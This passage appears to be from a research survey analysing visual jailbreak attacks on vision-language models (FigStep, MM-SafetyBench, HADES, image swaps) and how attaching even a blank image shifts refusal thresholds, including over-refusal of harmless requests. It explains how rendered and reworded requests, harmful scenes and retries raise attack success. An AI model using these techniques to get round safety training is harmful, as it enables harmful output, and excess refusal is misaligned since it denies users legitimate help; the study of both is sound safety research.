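The paper illustrates the three failures with examples but does not count them, so it is unclear how much of any model's apparent safety came from misreading. MiniGPT-4's mean attack success rate across the eight harmful scenarios was 0.7% with text only, 6.5% with the picture, 17.3% with rendered text and 17.9% with both. The image types rank in the same order as for LLaVA-1.5, but the rate for rendered text is about a third as high. Stronger safety training in the language model could explain the lower rates, but so could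 MiniGPT-4's tendency to describe the image, and a count of the failures would help separate the two.

Liu and colleagues conclude that models that follow instructions better are easier to compromise. Their evidence is a comparison of LLaVA with LLaVA-Phi, which uses a smaller language model. On the 168 questions, with the picture and caption, LLaVA averaged 77.33% and LLaVA-Phi 66.72%. The conclusion is reasonable but the evidence is weak, because the two language models differ in training as well as size, and the gap is fewer than 20 questions.

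### FigStep and whole instructions as rendered text

The rendered text in MM-SafetyBench contains only the key phrase, whereas *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) puts the whole harmful instruction into the image. Its attack became the usual reference for rendered text without any picture. The attack rewords the request as an unfinished text and draws that text as an image. A neutral written prompt then asks the model to fill in what is missing.

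Gong and colleagues tested it on 500 questions across ten topics, and people judged the responses. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | Plain question | FigStep |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.4 | 84.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 45.4 | 88.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 (Llama-2-Chat-7B) | 23.8 | 82.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna-7B) | 50.6 | 68.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna-13B) | 83.4 | 85.2 |
| CogVLM | 8.2 | 87.0 |
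| **Mean** | **44.80** | **82.50** |

The mean of 82.50% is not comparable with the MM-SafetyBench rates, because Gong and colleagues count an attack as successful if any one of five attempts gets a harmful answer. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, five attempts would succeed at least once in

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^5 \approx 67\%$$

of cases. In practice the attempts were not independent, as some questions worked almost every time and others almost never. When the researchers varied the number of attempts, FigStep succeeded on the first one for 82% of questions on LLaVA-1.5-13B, and for up to 60% on MiniGPT-4 and CogVLM.

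CogVLM's rise of 79 points is the largest in the table and the least informative about refusal. Gong and colleagues noticed that it handled text-only questions badly, often replying that the image contained no relevant information when there was no image. Its rate on plain questions is low because it failed to understand them, so much of the rise comes from giving the model an input it could process. Without CogVLM, the mean rises 29.5 points, from 52.1% to 81.6%, compared with 37.7 points for the full table.

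The choice of topics affects these averages, as it does in MM-SafetyBench. Three of the ten topics concern professional advice. On the Llama-2 version of MiniGPT-4, FigStep raised the success rate in those three from 67.3% with plain questions to 96.0%, and in the other seven from 5.1% to 76.9%.

*MLLM-Protector* (2024) repeated the FigStep attack on two sizes of LLaVA and found success rates near 100% in some scenarios. The attack succeeded less often on closed models. Its rate was 34% on GPT-4V and 48% on GPT-4o, compared with 18% and 28% for the plain question. Gong and colleagues attributed the low GPT-4V rate to a tool that OpenAI uses to detect harmful writing in images.

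### Rendering and rewording separated

FigStep rewords a request and renders it as a picture, so its total effect does not show how much rendering contributes. Gong and colleagues tested the two changes separately on 50 questions and three models. The table shows the attack success rates for the original question and the reworded request, each as ordinary text and as rendered text.

| Model | Question as text | Question rendered | Reworded request as text | Reworded request rendered (FigStep) |
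|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 32% | 0% | 60% | 92% |
| MiniGPT-4 (Llama-2) | 18% | 26% | 30% | 90% |
| CogVLM | 10% | 4% | 0% | 82% |

Rendering the original question as an image did not work as an attack. It reduced the success rate to zero on LLaVA-1.5, and on the other two models it changed the number of successes by three or four out of 50 questions, which is within chance. Rewording the question without rendering it raised the success rate by 28 points on LLaVA-1.5 and perhaps slightly on MiniGPT-4. Rendering the reworded request added another 32 points on LLaVA-1.5 and 60 on MiniGPT-4. CogVLM's text-only results are not very informative, for the reason given above.

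Rendering therefore had a large effect only when combined with the rewording. This rules out the simple explanation that safety training doesn't cover any words shown in an image, because the rendered question in the second column should then have succeeded too. Gong and colleagues think that a direct question triggers refusal more easily than a text to be completed, even when the question is in an image. The zero on LLaVA-1.5 may reflect such refusals, but they give no refusal rates, and the model could instead have described the image or answered off topic.

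The attack's success also depends on the written prompt. When Gong and colleagues sent the FigStep image with no accompanying text, the success rate fell to 4% on LLaVA-1.5, 34% on MiniGPT-4 and 0% on CogVLM. They infer that without a prompt the models did not understand what the user wanted. Legibility matters too, because a model that reads the image poorly is harder to attack. With two other renderings of the same text, the rate on MiniGPT-4 fell from 72% to 46% and 22%, but on LLaVA-1.5 only from 72% to 68% and 64%. An automated judge scored this test, and it gave lower rates than the human readers.

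### A rendered word alone

Gong and colleagues also compared FigStep with an earlier method that draws only the harmful word or phrase and leaves the rest of the request in the text. MM-SafetyBench takes a similar approach. They tested the Llama-2 version of MiniGPT-4 with 150 questions on illegal activity, hate speech and malware, none of which succeeded as plain text. The last row uses Liu and colleagues' query-relevant images.

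| Method | Illegal activity | Hate speech | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 82% | 38% | 86% |
| Rendered word alone | 28% | 18% | 30% |
| Query-relevant images | 38% | 22% | 38% |

A single rendered word was enough to get harmful answers to about a quarter of the questions that the model had never answered harmfully in plain text. FigStep got them for more than two thirds. Gong and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the request is in the image, since FigStep renders a whole instruction instead of one word. Their ablation gives reason to doubt this. FigStep also rewords the request as text for the model to complete, and rendering the whole question without that rewording worked badly.

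The wording of the written prompt also made a large difference. When Gong and colleagues tried ten further phrasings for each method, the rendered word reached 64%, 42% and 76% on the three topics, and FigStep reached 100%, 76% and 98%. The rendered word gained 35 points on average, and FigStep gained 23. Some of that gain comes from having more attempts, but the rate for a rendered word still depends heavily on the sentence that refers to it. Measuring how much the length of the rendered text contributes would require drawing one word, a phrase and the whole instruction, and giving all three the same completion task.

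## Adding a picture to a written caption

A written caption can state the key phrase of a request, which generated pictures often failed to convey in MM-SafetyBench. If the model can read the caption, any further effect of the picture must come from something else, such as giving the model a fuller idea of the request or making it less likely to refuse. The two main measurements of what the picture adds differ widely on LLaVA-1.5, at about 20 percentage points in HADES and less than one in MM-SafetyBench.

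### The HADES component tests

Li and colleagues measured the attack success rate after each stage of HADES, using the 750 instructions from their photograph tests. They began with the explicit request and an image of the written key phrase. They then masked the phrase in the request, so that it appeared only in the image. Next they placed a generated scene above the written phrase and left the masked text unchanged. The final stage added a panel of optimised noise, which raised the success rate on LLaVA-1.5 to 90.26%, but this stage tests the effect of optimised pixels rather than of what the picture shows.

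The models included an earlier LLaVA built on Llama-2-Chat, a language model with much stronger safety training than the one in LLaVA-1.5. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, followed by the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Caption, explicit request | Caption, masked request | Scene and caption, masked request | Change from masking | Change from the scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
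| LLaVA-1.5 | 65.60 | 58.13 | 78.53 | −7.47 | +20.40 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (LoRA) | 62.13 | 48.00 | 78.93 | −14.13 | +30.93 |
| LLaVA (Llama-2) | 31.07 | 37.60 | 64.93 | +6.53 | +27.33 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 34.40 | 51.33 | 71.60 | +16.93 | +20.27 |
| GPT-4V | 1.73 | 3.20 | 15.07 | +1.47 | +11.87 |

Li and colleagues report every stage as a change from the explicit request with its caption. On LLaVA-1.5, they report a gain of 12.93 points for the scene, but this figure combines the scene's effect with the loss from masking. Comparing the two masked conditions isolates the scene's effect, because both use the same text and caption.

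Masking alone raised the attack success rate on Gemini Pro Vision and GPT-4V but lowered it on LLaVA-1.5. Li and colleagues suggest that masking helps an attack by removing the phrase that triggers refusal, and hurts it when the model misreads the caption and takes the request for a harmless one. Gemini Pro Vision and GPT-4V read text well. LLaVA-1.5 read images poorly and had weak safety training, so masking had few refusals to prevent and was more likely to cause misreadings. If LLaVA-1.5 answered the masked requests it understood at the same rate as explicit ones, misreading about 11% of the captions would account for the drop in its rate.

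Adding the scene raised the rate of harmful answers in all five models, and in 23 of the 25 combinations of model and category. Both exceptions involved GPT-4V. It gave 24 harmful answers out of 750 with the caption alone and 113 with the scene, and the whole increase came from financial crime, privacy violation and violence. In the other two categories, animal abuse and self-harm, its total went from seven to six. Pictures of cruelty or injury may have prompted GPT-4V to refuse, but Li and colleagues give no refusal rates that would show this.

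### Why MM-SafetyBench found almost no gain

In MM-SafetyBench, adding a generated picture to the rendered phrase raised LLaVA-1.5's average by 0.62 points on the smaller version of the model and 0.76 on the larger. The changes in individual scenarios look like noise. For hate speech, the score rose 8 points on the smaller version and fell 2.5 on the larger. For privacy violation, it fell 4 points on the smaller version and rose 5 on the larger. When Gou and colleagues repeated the benchmark on five open models, adding the picture changed the average by between −2 and +6 points.

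In the eight clearly harmful scenarios, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 started from 55.2% with rendered text and gained only 0.4 points from the picture. In HADES, the same model started from a similar 58.13% and rose by 20 points, so a lack of room to rise doesn't explain the difference.

Liu and colleagues generated a photo of only the key phrase, so their picture mostly repeated the caption. Li and colleagues had a language model turn the whole instruction into a description of a scene. Their picture could therefore show an action, a target and a setting that the caption left out. They also revised each scene over several rounds to make it more harmful, whereas Liu and colleagues used the generator's output unchanged.

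The accompanying text may have mattered too. In the combined condition of MM-SafetyBench, the text directs the model to the phrase at the bottom of the image, so the model can ignore the picture. The HADES text refers to an object, concept or behaviour in the image without specifying where, so it could refer to the scene. Neither study varied this wording while keeping the image fixed.

The choice of categories may have contributed to the gap between HADES and MM-SafetyBench, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. Li and colleagues chose categories related to the visual world and keywords that an image could depict accurately, while MM-SafetyBench includes subjects that are hard to draw, such as malware and fraud. However, the scene also added between 14 and 30 points across the five models in the HADES privacy and financial categories, whose instructions Li and colleagues describe as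 typically abstract. In MM-SafetyBench's physical harm scenario, which is fairly easy to depict, the picture added only 2 points on the smaller LLaVA-1.5 and 3.5 on the larger.

Repeated attempts could have enlarged the HADES gains on open models. Because these models often misread captions, Li and colleagues kept prompting them until the response named the key phrase, up to a limit of five retries. A refusal that doesn't name the phrase would also lead to a retry, which gives the model another chance to comply. Suppose the chance of a harmful answer on each attempt is 10% with the caption and 15% with the scene added. Over five independent attempts, the rates become

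$$1 - 0.90^5 \approx 41\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.85^5 \approx 56\%$$

so a gap of 5 points grows to 15. But Li and colleagues used retries only for the open models, and the scene still added 20 points on Gemini Pro Vision and 12 on GPT-4V. The retries also weaken an earlier comparison. The 65.60% for a caption beside an explicit request may be somewhat inflated relative to the 68.13% for a photograph, because the photograph test apparently had no retries.

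The judges also differed. Li and colleagues used Beaver-dam-7B, and Liu and colleagues used GPT-4. The best available check is *MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which ran both attacks on six open models, including LLaVA-1.5, using the same 200 harmful requests, and scored the responses with two judges. With GPT-4 as the judge, HADES had an average success rate of 54.1%, and the combined images from MM-SafetyBench had one of 39.1%. With a classifier from HarmBench, the benchmark that supplied the requests, the rates were 26.4% and 22.2%. Changing the judge cut HADES's lead from 15.0 percentage points to 4.2.

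Weng and colleagues suggest that models often describe the harmful content of an image without carrying out the request. Their GPT-4 judge received only the answer and checked it for unsafe content, so it would tend to count such a description as a successful attack. The HarmBench classifier may reject it because it doesn't fulfil the request. A vivid, harmful scene gives a model more to describe than a photo of one phrase does, so a lenient judge could inflate the success rate of HADES in particular.

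Weng and colleagues used the complete HADES attack, including the noise, so this comparison doesn't isolate the scene's contribution. On Qwen-VL, the MM-SafetyBench images even did better than HADES under both judges, at 51% against 30% according to GPT-4 and 27% against 11% according to the classifier.

The discrepancy most likely comes from the content of the pictures and the choice of judge, but no published experiment has measured how much each contributed. A fairly small test could do so by pairing the same caption with a HADES scene and with a plain photo of the key phrase, sending each pair once with the same masked request, and having both judges label all the responses.

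### Added harmfulness or help with understanding

Li and colleagues give the scene two roles. It adds harmful content to the image, where the masked text has already directed the model's attention. It also supplies context that helps the model understand the masked request, especially when the model reads the caption poorly.

Better understanding could explain some of the results on the LLaVA models. Masking lowered the rate most on the LoRA version of LLaVA-1.5, and adding the scene also raised it most on that version. On the fully trained version, masking lowered the rate in the animal abuse category by 16 points, and the scene then raised it by almost 35. But the scene also raised the rate by 27 points on the LLaVA built on Llama-2, where masking had already raised it, so a large gain doesn't require an earlier loss from misreading.

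This explanation can be tested with the same kind of ratio that compared pictures with rendered text in MM-SafetyBench. If the scene only improves understanding, the largest share of masked requests that the model could have understood from the caption alone is the rate with the caption alone divided by the rate with the scene added. This limit is 74% for LLaVA-1.5, 61% for its LoRA version, 58% for the Llama-2 model and 72% for Gemini Pro Vision. Those values are possible, though 72% is rather low for a model that reads text well. The limit for GPT-4V is 21%, and it is hard to believe that GPT-4V failed to understand four out of five requests in which a short phrase was written clearly in the image.

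So with GPT-4V, the scene probably did more than clarify the request. It may have weakened refusal, or it may have led to descriptions that Beaver-dam-7B labelled as harmful. The calculation assumes that the model is as likely to give a harmful answer when it needs the scene to understand a request as when it doesn't. That may not be exactly true, but a moderate difference would not make 21% plausible.

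Li and colleagues tested pictures from successive rounds of revision, and the attack success rate rose with the number of rounds for every model they compared. This is better evidence for the effect of a picture's harmfulness than a comparison of a harmful scene with no scene, because each condition contains a generated picture and the same caption. They published the rates only as a chart.

The trend still doesn't isolate the effect of harmfulness. A language model scored each picture from a written description, so the process favoured pictures whose harm another model could recognise and describe. Li and colleagues also asked for scenes with a prominent main subject and little clutter. Later pictures may therefore have been clearer as well as more harmful, and a clearer picture would help the model being tested understand the request. With human ratings of clarity and harm, researchers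 could compare pictures that are equally clear but differ in harm.

Li and colleagues also sorted the successful attacks on the two closed models by how the response began. The model either named the key phrase from the caption, described the scene, or went straight to the instruction. The last group was the largest, but the other two were also considerable. They conclude that most successes reflect a conflict between following instructions and avoiding harm, and that training on images may strengthen instruction-following at the expense of harm avoidance.

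A response that describes the scene shows that the model processed the picture, but the model might have complied with the same request given the caption alone. A response that doesn't mention the picture is equally uninformative, because the model may still have used it. Comparing the responses to each request with and without the picture would be more useful. Requests that succeeded only with the picture could reveal what it contributed, and the failed responses to the caption alone would show whether the model had refused or misunderstood.

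The main weakness of the design is that it never pairs the same caption with a different picture. Adding the scene changes the size and layout of the image and, at the same time, introduces a picture that is detailed, relevant to the request and harmful. The blank canvas in the photograph tests does not separate these changes, because it had no caption and accompanied an explicit request. Placing the same caption below a blank panel, an unrelated picture and a harmless picture on the same subject would separate them. Experimenters would also need to ask the model to restate each request, since a relevant picture could either improve the model's understanding of the request or make it less likely to refuse.

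### Unrelated pictures beside the same words

Later work by Chen and colleagues includes some of these controls. They took a FigStep image, which contains the whole request as rendered text, and placed it in one quarter of a larger image. They filled the other three quarters with plain colour, unrelated photographs or scenes generated to match the request, and kept the rendered text and accompanying prompt the same. The table gives attack success rates in per cent on 313 requests.

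| Model | Rendered text alone | With plain panels | With unrelated photographs | With relevant scenes | Relevant minus unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13 | 13 | 14 | 15 | +1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 14 | 28 | 38 | 36 | −2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29 | 46 | 64 | 60 | −4 |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 73 | 81 | 89 | 86 | −3 |

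On the three models that responded most, pictures beside the text clearly raised the rate, but relevant scenes raised it no more than unrelated photographs did. Plain panels produced much of the rise. On Gemma, relevant scenes added 31 points to the rate for rendered text alone, and unrelated photographs added 35. Without the controls, an experimenter might have attributed all 31 points to what the scenes depict.

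Smaller text could partly explain the increase from text alone to plain panels. Chen and colleagues checked this by shrinking the text without adding panels. On Gemma, averaged over three attempts per request, the smaller text made almost no difference, and the panels then added about 10 points. Replacing the plain panels with unrelated photographs added another 7 points in the repeated test, much less than the 17 in the single-attempt comparison but still too large to attribute to chance.

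The results don't rule out a small effect of relevance. The test on Gemma would have reliably detected only differences of about 9 points or more, and the relevant scenes were generated while the unrelated pictures were real photographs. A human check of 250 responses also suggested that the judge overrated success with unrelated photographs by about 3 points and underrated it with relevant scenes by about as much. Correcting for this on Gemma would turn the relevant scenes' 4-point deficit into a lead of about 3 points. Either difference is far smaller than the gains in HADES.

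The rendered text contained the whole request, which is a more important difference from HADES. Because the scene had no missing details to supply, this experiment gives little evidence about whether pictures help a model understand a caption that names only a key phrase. It does show that adding a relevant picture can produce a large gain for reasons other than its relevance.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues controlled for the type of picture. They used a grid of twelve tiles, with parts of the request written in three and generated scenes in the other nine. They then paired each request with scenes made for a different one, so the pictures were still harmful and came from the same generator but no longer matched the text.

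| Model | Matching scenes | Swapped scenes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29 | 27 | −2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29 | 17 | −12 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 57 | 55 | −2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66 | 60 | −6 |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 84 | 81 | −3 |

The drop was statistically clear only on Qwen3-VL-8B, where three attempts per request gave almost the same drop, 11.9 points. The table omits Claude because its provider's interface blocked about 42% of the requests with matching scenes and 1% of those with swapped scenes, so the rates can't be compared. Most swaps also changed the category of harm, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen with swaps inside each category. The rate still fell, from 23.2% to 14.3%. On a second set of 119 requests, the original kind of swap lowered the rate by 6 points, which could be due to chance.

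A keyword search found that Qwen's share of refusals rose from about 50% to 64% when the matching scenes were swapped for others, enough to account for the fall in attack success. If the matching scenes had mainly helped Qwen understand the request, swapping them should have produced more confused or off-topic replies. Li and colleagues proposed two roles for the pictures, and this result suggests that the pictures affected Qwen's refusals more than its understanding, at least when the full request was also in writing.

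It is less clear whether the matching scenes weakened refusal or the mismatched ones strengthened it. With unrelated photographs in the nine tiles, Qwen's rate was 24%, between the rates for matching and swapped scenes. This would fit a model that refuses more often when the pictures show harmful content unrelated to the text, and it counts against the idea that more harmful pictures always produce more harmful answers. Gemma's rate, by contrast, was 41% with unrelated photographs and at least 60% with generated scenes of either kind. The generated scenes were more harmful than the photographs, but they were also synthetic. Chen and colleagues describe a control with harmless generated pictures that would separate these two properties, but they did not run it.

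## The effect of attaching any image

In tests by Chen and colleagues, photographs unrelated to a request often raised attack success as much as relevant scenes did, so the mere presence of an image might affect refusal. Zhang and colleagues tested this by attaching a blank canvas to text requests that never mention an image. The canvas clearly changed how readily most of their models refused, making some refuse more and others less.

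### Models, requests and conditions

Zhang and colleagues tested 17 models whose weights are public. Five of these have an optional reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. They tested those five with the mode off and on, for a total of 22 settings.

The requests came from OR-Bench, a benchmark of over-refusal. They include 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. With text only, the settings refused between 3.5% and 87.4% of the harmless requests, so in most of them the rate had room to move either way. Each setting received every request in five forms:

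- the text alone
- the text with a blank white canvas of 1024 by 768 pixels
- the text with one photograph, the same for every request
- the text with one of 20 everyday photographs, used in rotation
- the text with a long passage of neutral filler and no image

A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, labelled each response as a direct refusal, an indirect refusal or an answer, and both types of refusal counted as refusals. A second judge, Llama-3-70B, labelled the text-only and blank-image responses and agreed with the first on 95.3% of them.

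### Separation and threshold

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology and electronics, uses one number for a model's refusal threshold and another for how accurately the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones when it refuses or complies.

The theory assumes that every request produces evidence of harm, and that the model refuses when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence from harmless requests follows a bell curve, and the evidence from harmful requests follows another of the same width, centred higher. The separation *d′* is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. The threshold *c* is measured from the midpoint between them.

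With the midpoint at zero, the harmful curve is centred at *d′*/2 and the harmless curve at −*d′*/2. The share of requests that the model refuses is the part of each curve above *c*. For the harmful share *H* and the harmless share *F*, this gives

$$H = \Phi\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right) \qquad\qquad F = \Phi\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right)$$

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Its inverse, *z*, turns each share back into a position on the curve, so *z(H)* = *d′*/2 − *c* and *z(F)* = −*d′*/2 − *c*. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the separation, and adding them gives the threshold:

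$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

A lower *c* means that the model refuses more. Zhang and colleagues reverse the sign when they report a change, so that a positive shift means more refusal:

$$\Delta = -(c_{\text{image}} - c_{\text{text}})$$

They also add 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each total, because *z* is infinite at 0% and 100%.

Other researchers have applied these measures to language models without images. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses them to study when a model should act. Gupta and Tanwisuth (*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, 2026) used them to study refusal in 13 models. They found that changing the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, affected the threshold much more than the separation.

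### The Clean LLaVA-1.5 checkpoint

The clearest case is Clean, a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B from *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) found harmful examples in LLaVA's training data and made Clean by retraining the model without them. Attaching a blank image cut Clean's refusals of harmful requests by more than half and its refusals of harmless requests by an even larger proportion.

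| Input | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | *z(H)* | *z(F)* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 61.8% | 20.9% | +0.30 | −0.81 | 1.11 | +0.25 |
| Blank image | 29.3% | 4.8% | −0.54 | −1.66 | 1.12 | +1.10 |

The threshold shift is −(1.10 − 0.25) = −0.85, while the separation hardly changed. The model's refusals distinguished harmful from harmless requests about as well as before, but it needed much more evidence of harm to refuse.

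The harmful requests alone could not have shown this. If the model had still refused 20.9% of the harmless requests, the same fall in harmful refusals would have lowered *d′* from 1.11 to 0.27, a severe loss of discrimination.

### Stricter and looser models

The blank image clearly shifted the threshold (the 95% interval excludes zero) in 17 of the 22 settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. The five unclear results came from GLM-4.6V-Flash with reasoning off, and from Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning on and off. The refusal rates (in per cent) and threshold shifts for a selection of the settings were as follows.

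| Setting | Harmful: text → blank | Harmless: text → blank | Shift, blank | Shift, one photograph | Shift, filler text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 71.0 → 89.2 | 5.8 → 23.0 | +0.76 | +0.84 | +0.31 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90.1 → 96.8 | 40.0 → 74.1 | +0.73 | +0.86 | −0.05 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.9 → 92.5 | 4.5 → 15.6 | +0.69 | +0.63 | +0.87 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 96.9 → 98.5 | 50.3 → 77.6 | +0.52 | +0.53 | −0.08 |
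| LLaVA-1.5-7B Mixed | 87.2 → 95.4 | 56.8 → 71.9 | +0.48 | +0.69 | +0.07 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning off | 98.6 → 98.9 | 81.4 → 71.1 | −0.12 (unclear) | +0.10 | +0.63 |
| Pixtral-12B | 48.2 → 23.8 | 3.6 → 4.2 | −0.29 | −0.22 | +0.06 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 97.5 → 93.4 | 50.8 → 27.8 | −0.54 | −0.49 | −0.08 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, reasoning on | 77.1 → 60.7 | 12.9 → 2.4 | −0.64 | −0.54 | +0.38 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B Clean | 61.8 → 29.3 | 20.9 → 4.8 | −0.85 | −0.66 | −0.11 |
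| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning on | 90.7 → 71.0 | 22.9 → 3.0 | −0.95 | −0.92 | −0.09 |

In the stricter models, attaching an image mainly affects ordinary users, whose harmless requests are refused more often. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 40% of the harmless requests as plain text and 74% with a blank canvas attached. The looser models became less safe, as their refusals of harmful requests fell by between 4 and 32.5 points. Li and colleagues concluded in their study of safety neurons that refusal depends mainly on the text, but here an image with no content changed the refusal rate by more than 30 points in some models.

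The average size of the shift, ignoring its direction, was 0.42. For comparison, Gupta and Tanwisuth's system prompts for prioritising refusal and for prioritising answering differed by 0.25 on average. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and requests, but a blank image seems to matter at least as much as a fairly direct instruction.

Chance is unlikely to explain the overall result. It would make about one of the 22 comparisons look clear, but 16 of the 17 clear shifts remained so under a stricter test that allows for this. In another check, which doesn't assume bell curves, Zhang and colleagues counted the requests in each setting that changed from answer to refusal and those that changed from refusal to answer. In 14 settings, one kind of change clearly outnumbered the other for both harmful and harmless requests, and it was always the same kind for both.

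In some models, the image did more than shift the threshold. The separation fell clearly in eight settings and rose in three. Pixtral-12B counts as looser, but the blank image halved its refusals of harmful requests without lowering its refusals of harmless ones. Its separation fell by 0.75, far more than its threshold moved, so the image mainly made its refusals worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

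### What might set the direction

Zhang and colleagues do not explain why some models become stricter and others looser. The results for the two LLaVA-1.5 checkpoints suggest that training data is part of the reason. Zong and colleagues trained the Mixed version with about 3,000 additional image-based safety examples from their VLGuard dataset. The blank image made the Mixed version stricter by 0.48 and the Clean version looser by 0.85.

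VLGuard may have taught the model to associate images with refusal. Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in two newer models fine-tuned on VLGuard, in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*. Adding a white image to harmless instructions raised the refusal rate from 17.6% to 42.2% on Qwen2-VL-7B, and from 38.0% to 48.7% on InternVL2.5-8B. They attribute the excess caution to the training data, in which most responses to unsafe examples were simple refusals. They did not report the same comparison for the models before fine-tuning, so the white image's effect on those is unknown.

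Safety examples with images can't be the only influence. With the same weights, InternVL3.5-8B became looser with reasoning off (−0.26) and slightly stricter with reasoning on (+0.15). The Instruct version of Qwen3-VL-8B became stricter (+0.52), while the Thinking version became looser (−0.54). But reasoning doesn't have a consistent effect, since MiMo-VL became much looser in both modes and Kimi-VL became stricter in both its Instruct and Thinking versions.

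### Photographs, image size and added length

Everyday photographs had almost the same effect as the blank canvas. Across the 22 settings, the shift from the canvas correlated at 0.97 with the shift from the single photograph and at 0.93 with the shift from the 20 photographs. The average size of the shift was 0.43 in both photograph conditions, nearly identical to that for the canvas. Colour, detail and recognisable objects therefore made little difference in most models.

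Some models were exceptions. The canvas shifted GLM-4.6V-Flash with reasoning off by only −0.05, but the single photograph shifted it by −0.38 and the 20 photographs by −0.54. The Instruct version of Kimi-VL shifted by +0.64 with the canvas and only +0.12 with the 20 photographs.

In a second run, Zhang and colleagues varied the size and number of blank images in 17 of the settings. The images added between 194 and 4,160 visual tokens, depending on the model and the image. None of the 15 settings with a clear shift in the first run changed direction under any of these variations. In 11 of the 12 settings where the researchers could shrink the image, a small image produced at least 77% of the standard image's shift. On Qwen3-VL-2B, the shift was +0.76 with 194 tokens and +0.77 with 3,074.

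More images sometimes had a larger effect. The Instruct version of Kimi-VL shifted by +0.63 with the single standard canvas and by +1.24 with four small canvases that had about as many tokens in total. On MiMo-VL with reasoning off, the shift grew from −0.86 to −1.26.

Because an image makes the input longer, the second run also included filler text with the same number of tokens as the image. The filler moved the threshold much less than the image did in nine of the 15 settings and in the opposite direction in two. In the other four (Gemma-3-12B, InternVL3.5-8B in both modes, and MiMo-VL with reasoning off), the filler's effect was about as large as the image's or larger, so added length could explain the image's effect there.

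The filler normally came before the request and the image usually came after it, so position could have mattered too. Zhang and colleagues therefore also placed filler after the request. The image still moved the threshold further than the filler did in 10 of the 12 settings where this comparison was possible and the image had a clear effect.

### Where the image acts inside the model

What a language model computes at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. When an image follows the request, the model therefore processes the words of the request exactly as it would without an image. Zhang and colleagues placed the image after the request in 19 settings, and the threshold still shifted clearly in 14 of them. In those 14 settings, the image must have its effect after the request, either in the last few tokens before the response or in the response itself.

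The researchers next tested whether those later positions need information from the image. A model passes information from earlier tokens to later ones through attention. In five models, the researchers blocked attention from every later position to the visual tokens, but kept those tokens in the input so that its length stayed the same. The table gives refusal rates in per cent. Qwen3-VL-8B and Kimi-VL are the Instruct versions, and MiMo-VL ran with reasoning turned off.

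| Model and requests | Text only | Blank image | Blank image, attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL, harmful | 93.9 | 67.9 | 96.0 |
| MiMo-VL, harmless | 42.6 | 19.9 | 52.7 |
| LLaVA Clean, harmful | 61.1 | 29.2 | 55.0 |
| LLaVA Clean, harmless | 20.0 | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| LLaVA Mixed, harmful | 87.0 | 95.6 | 91.0 |
| LLaVA Mixed, harmless | 54.3 | 67.8 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, harmless | 46 | 82 | 55 |
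| Kimi-VL, harmless | 10 | 26 | 17 |

The block moved the refusal rate back towards the text-only rate, or past it, in four of the five models. The result for Kimi-VL is in the same direction, but it is based on 100 requests and could be due to chance.

The block did not restore the text-only state exactly. On harmless requests, MiMo-VL was 10 points above its text-only rate, perhaps because the visual tokens still changed the positions of the tokens after them. On the Clean LLaVA checkpoint, the block recovered about four fifths of the refusals lost on harmful requests but less than a third of those lost on harmless ones. Both LLaVA checkpoints also place the image before the request, so the block affects how they process the request as well as the final steps.

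Zhang and colleagues also tested for the effect before the model began responding. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) found that text models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal. Zhang and colleagues used that paper's method to measure the refusal signal in the hidden state (the vector the model has computed so far) at the last input token. Attaching an image moved the signal in the same direction as the refusal rate in three of the five models. The change in the signal accounted for 56% of the rise in refusals of harmless requests on Qwen3-VL-8B and 81% of the fall on Clean LLaVA. On MiMo-VL, it predicted about twice the fall that occurred. The signal hardly moved on Kimi-VL and Mixed LLaVA, although refusals rose by 19 and 15 points.

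The most direct test altered the hidden state, but only in Qwen3-VL-8B and on 100 harmless requests. It used the average change that a blank image makes to the hidden state at the last input token. Adding this change when the input was text alone raised the number of refusals from 44 to 65, and subtracting it when the blank image was attached lowered the number from 81 to 64. Changing one vector at one layer thus reproduced or removed about half of the image's effect, while random changes of the same size had no clear effect.

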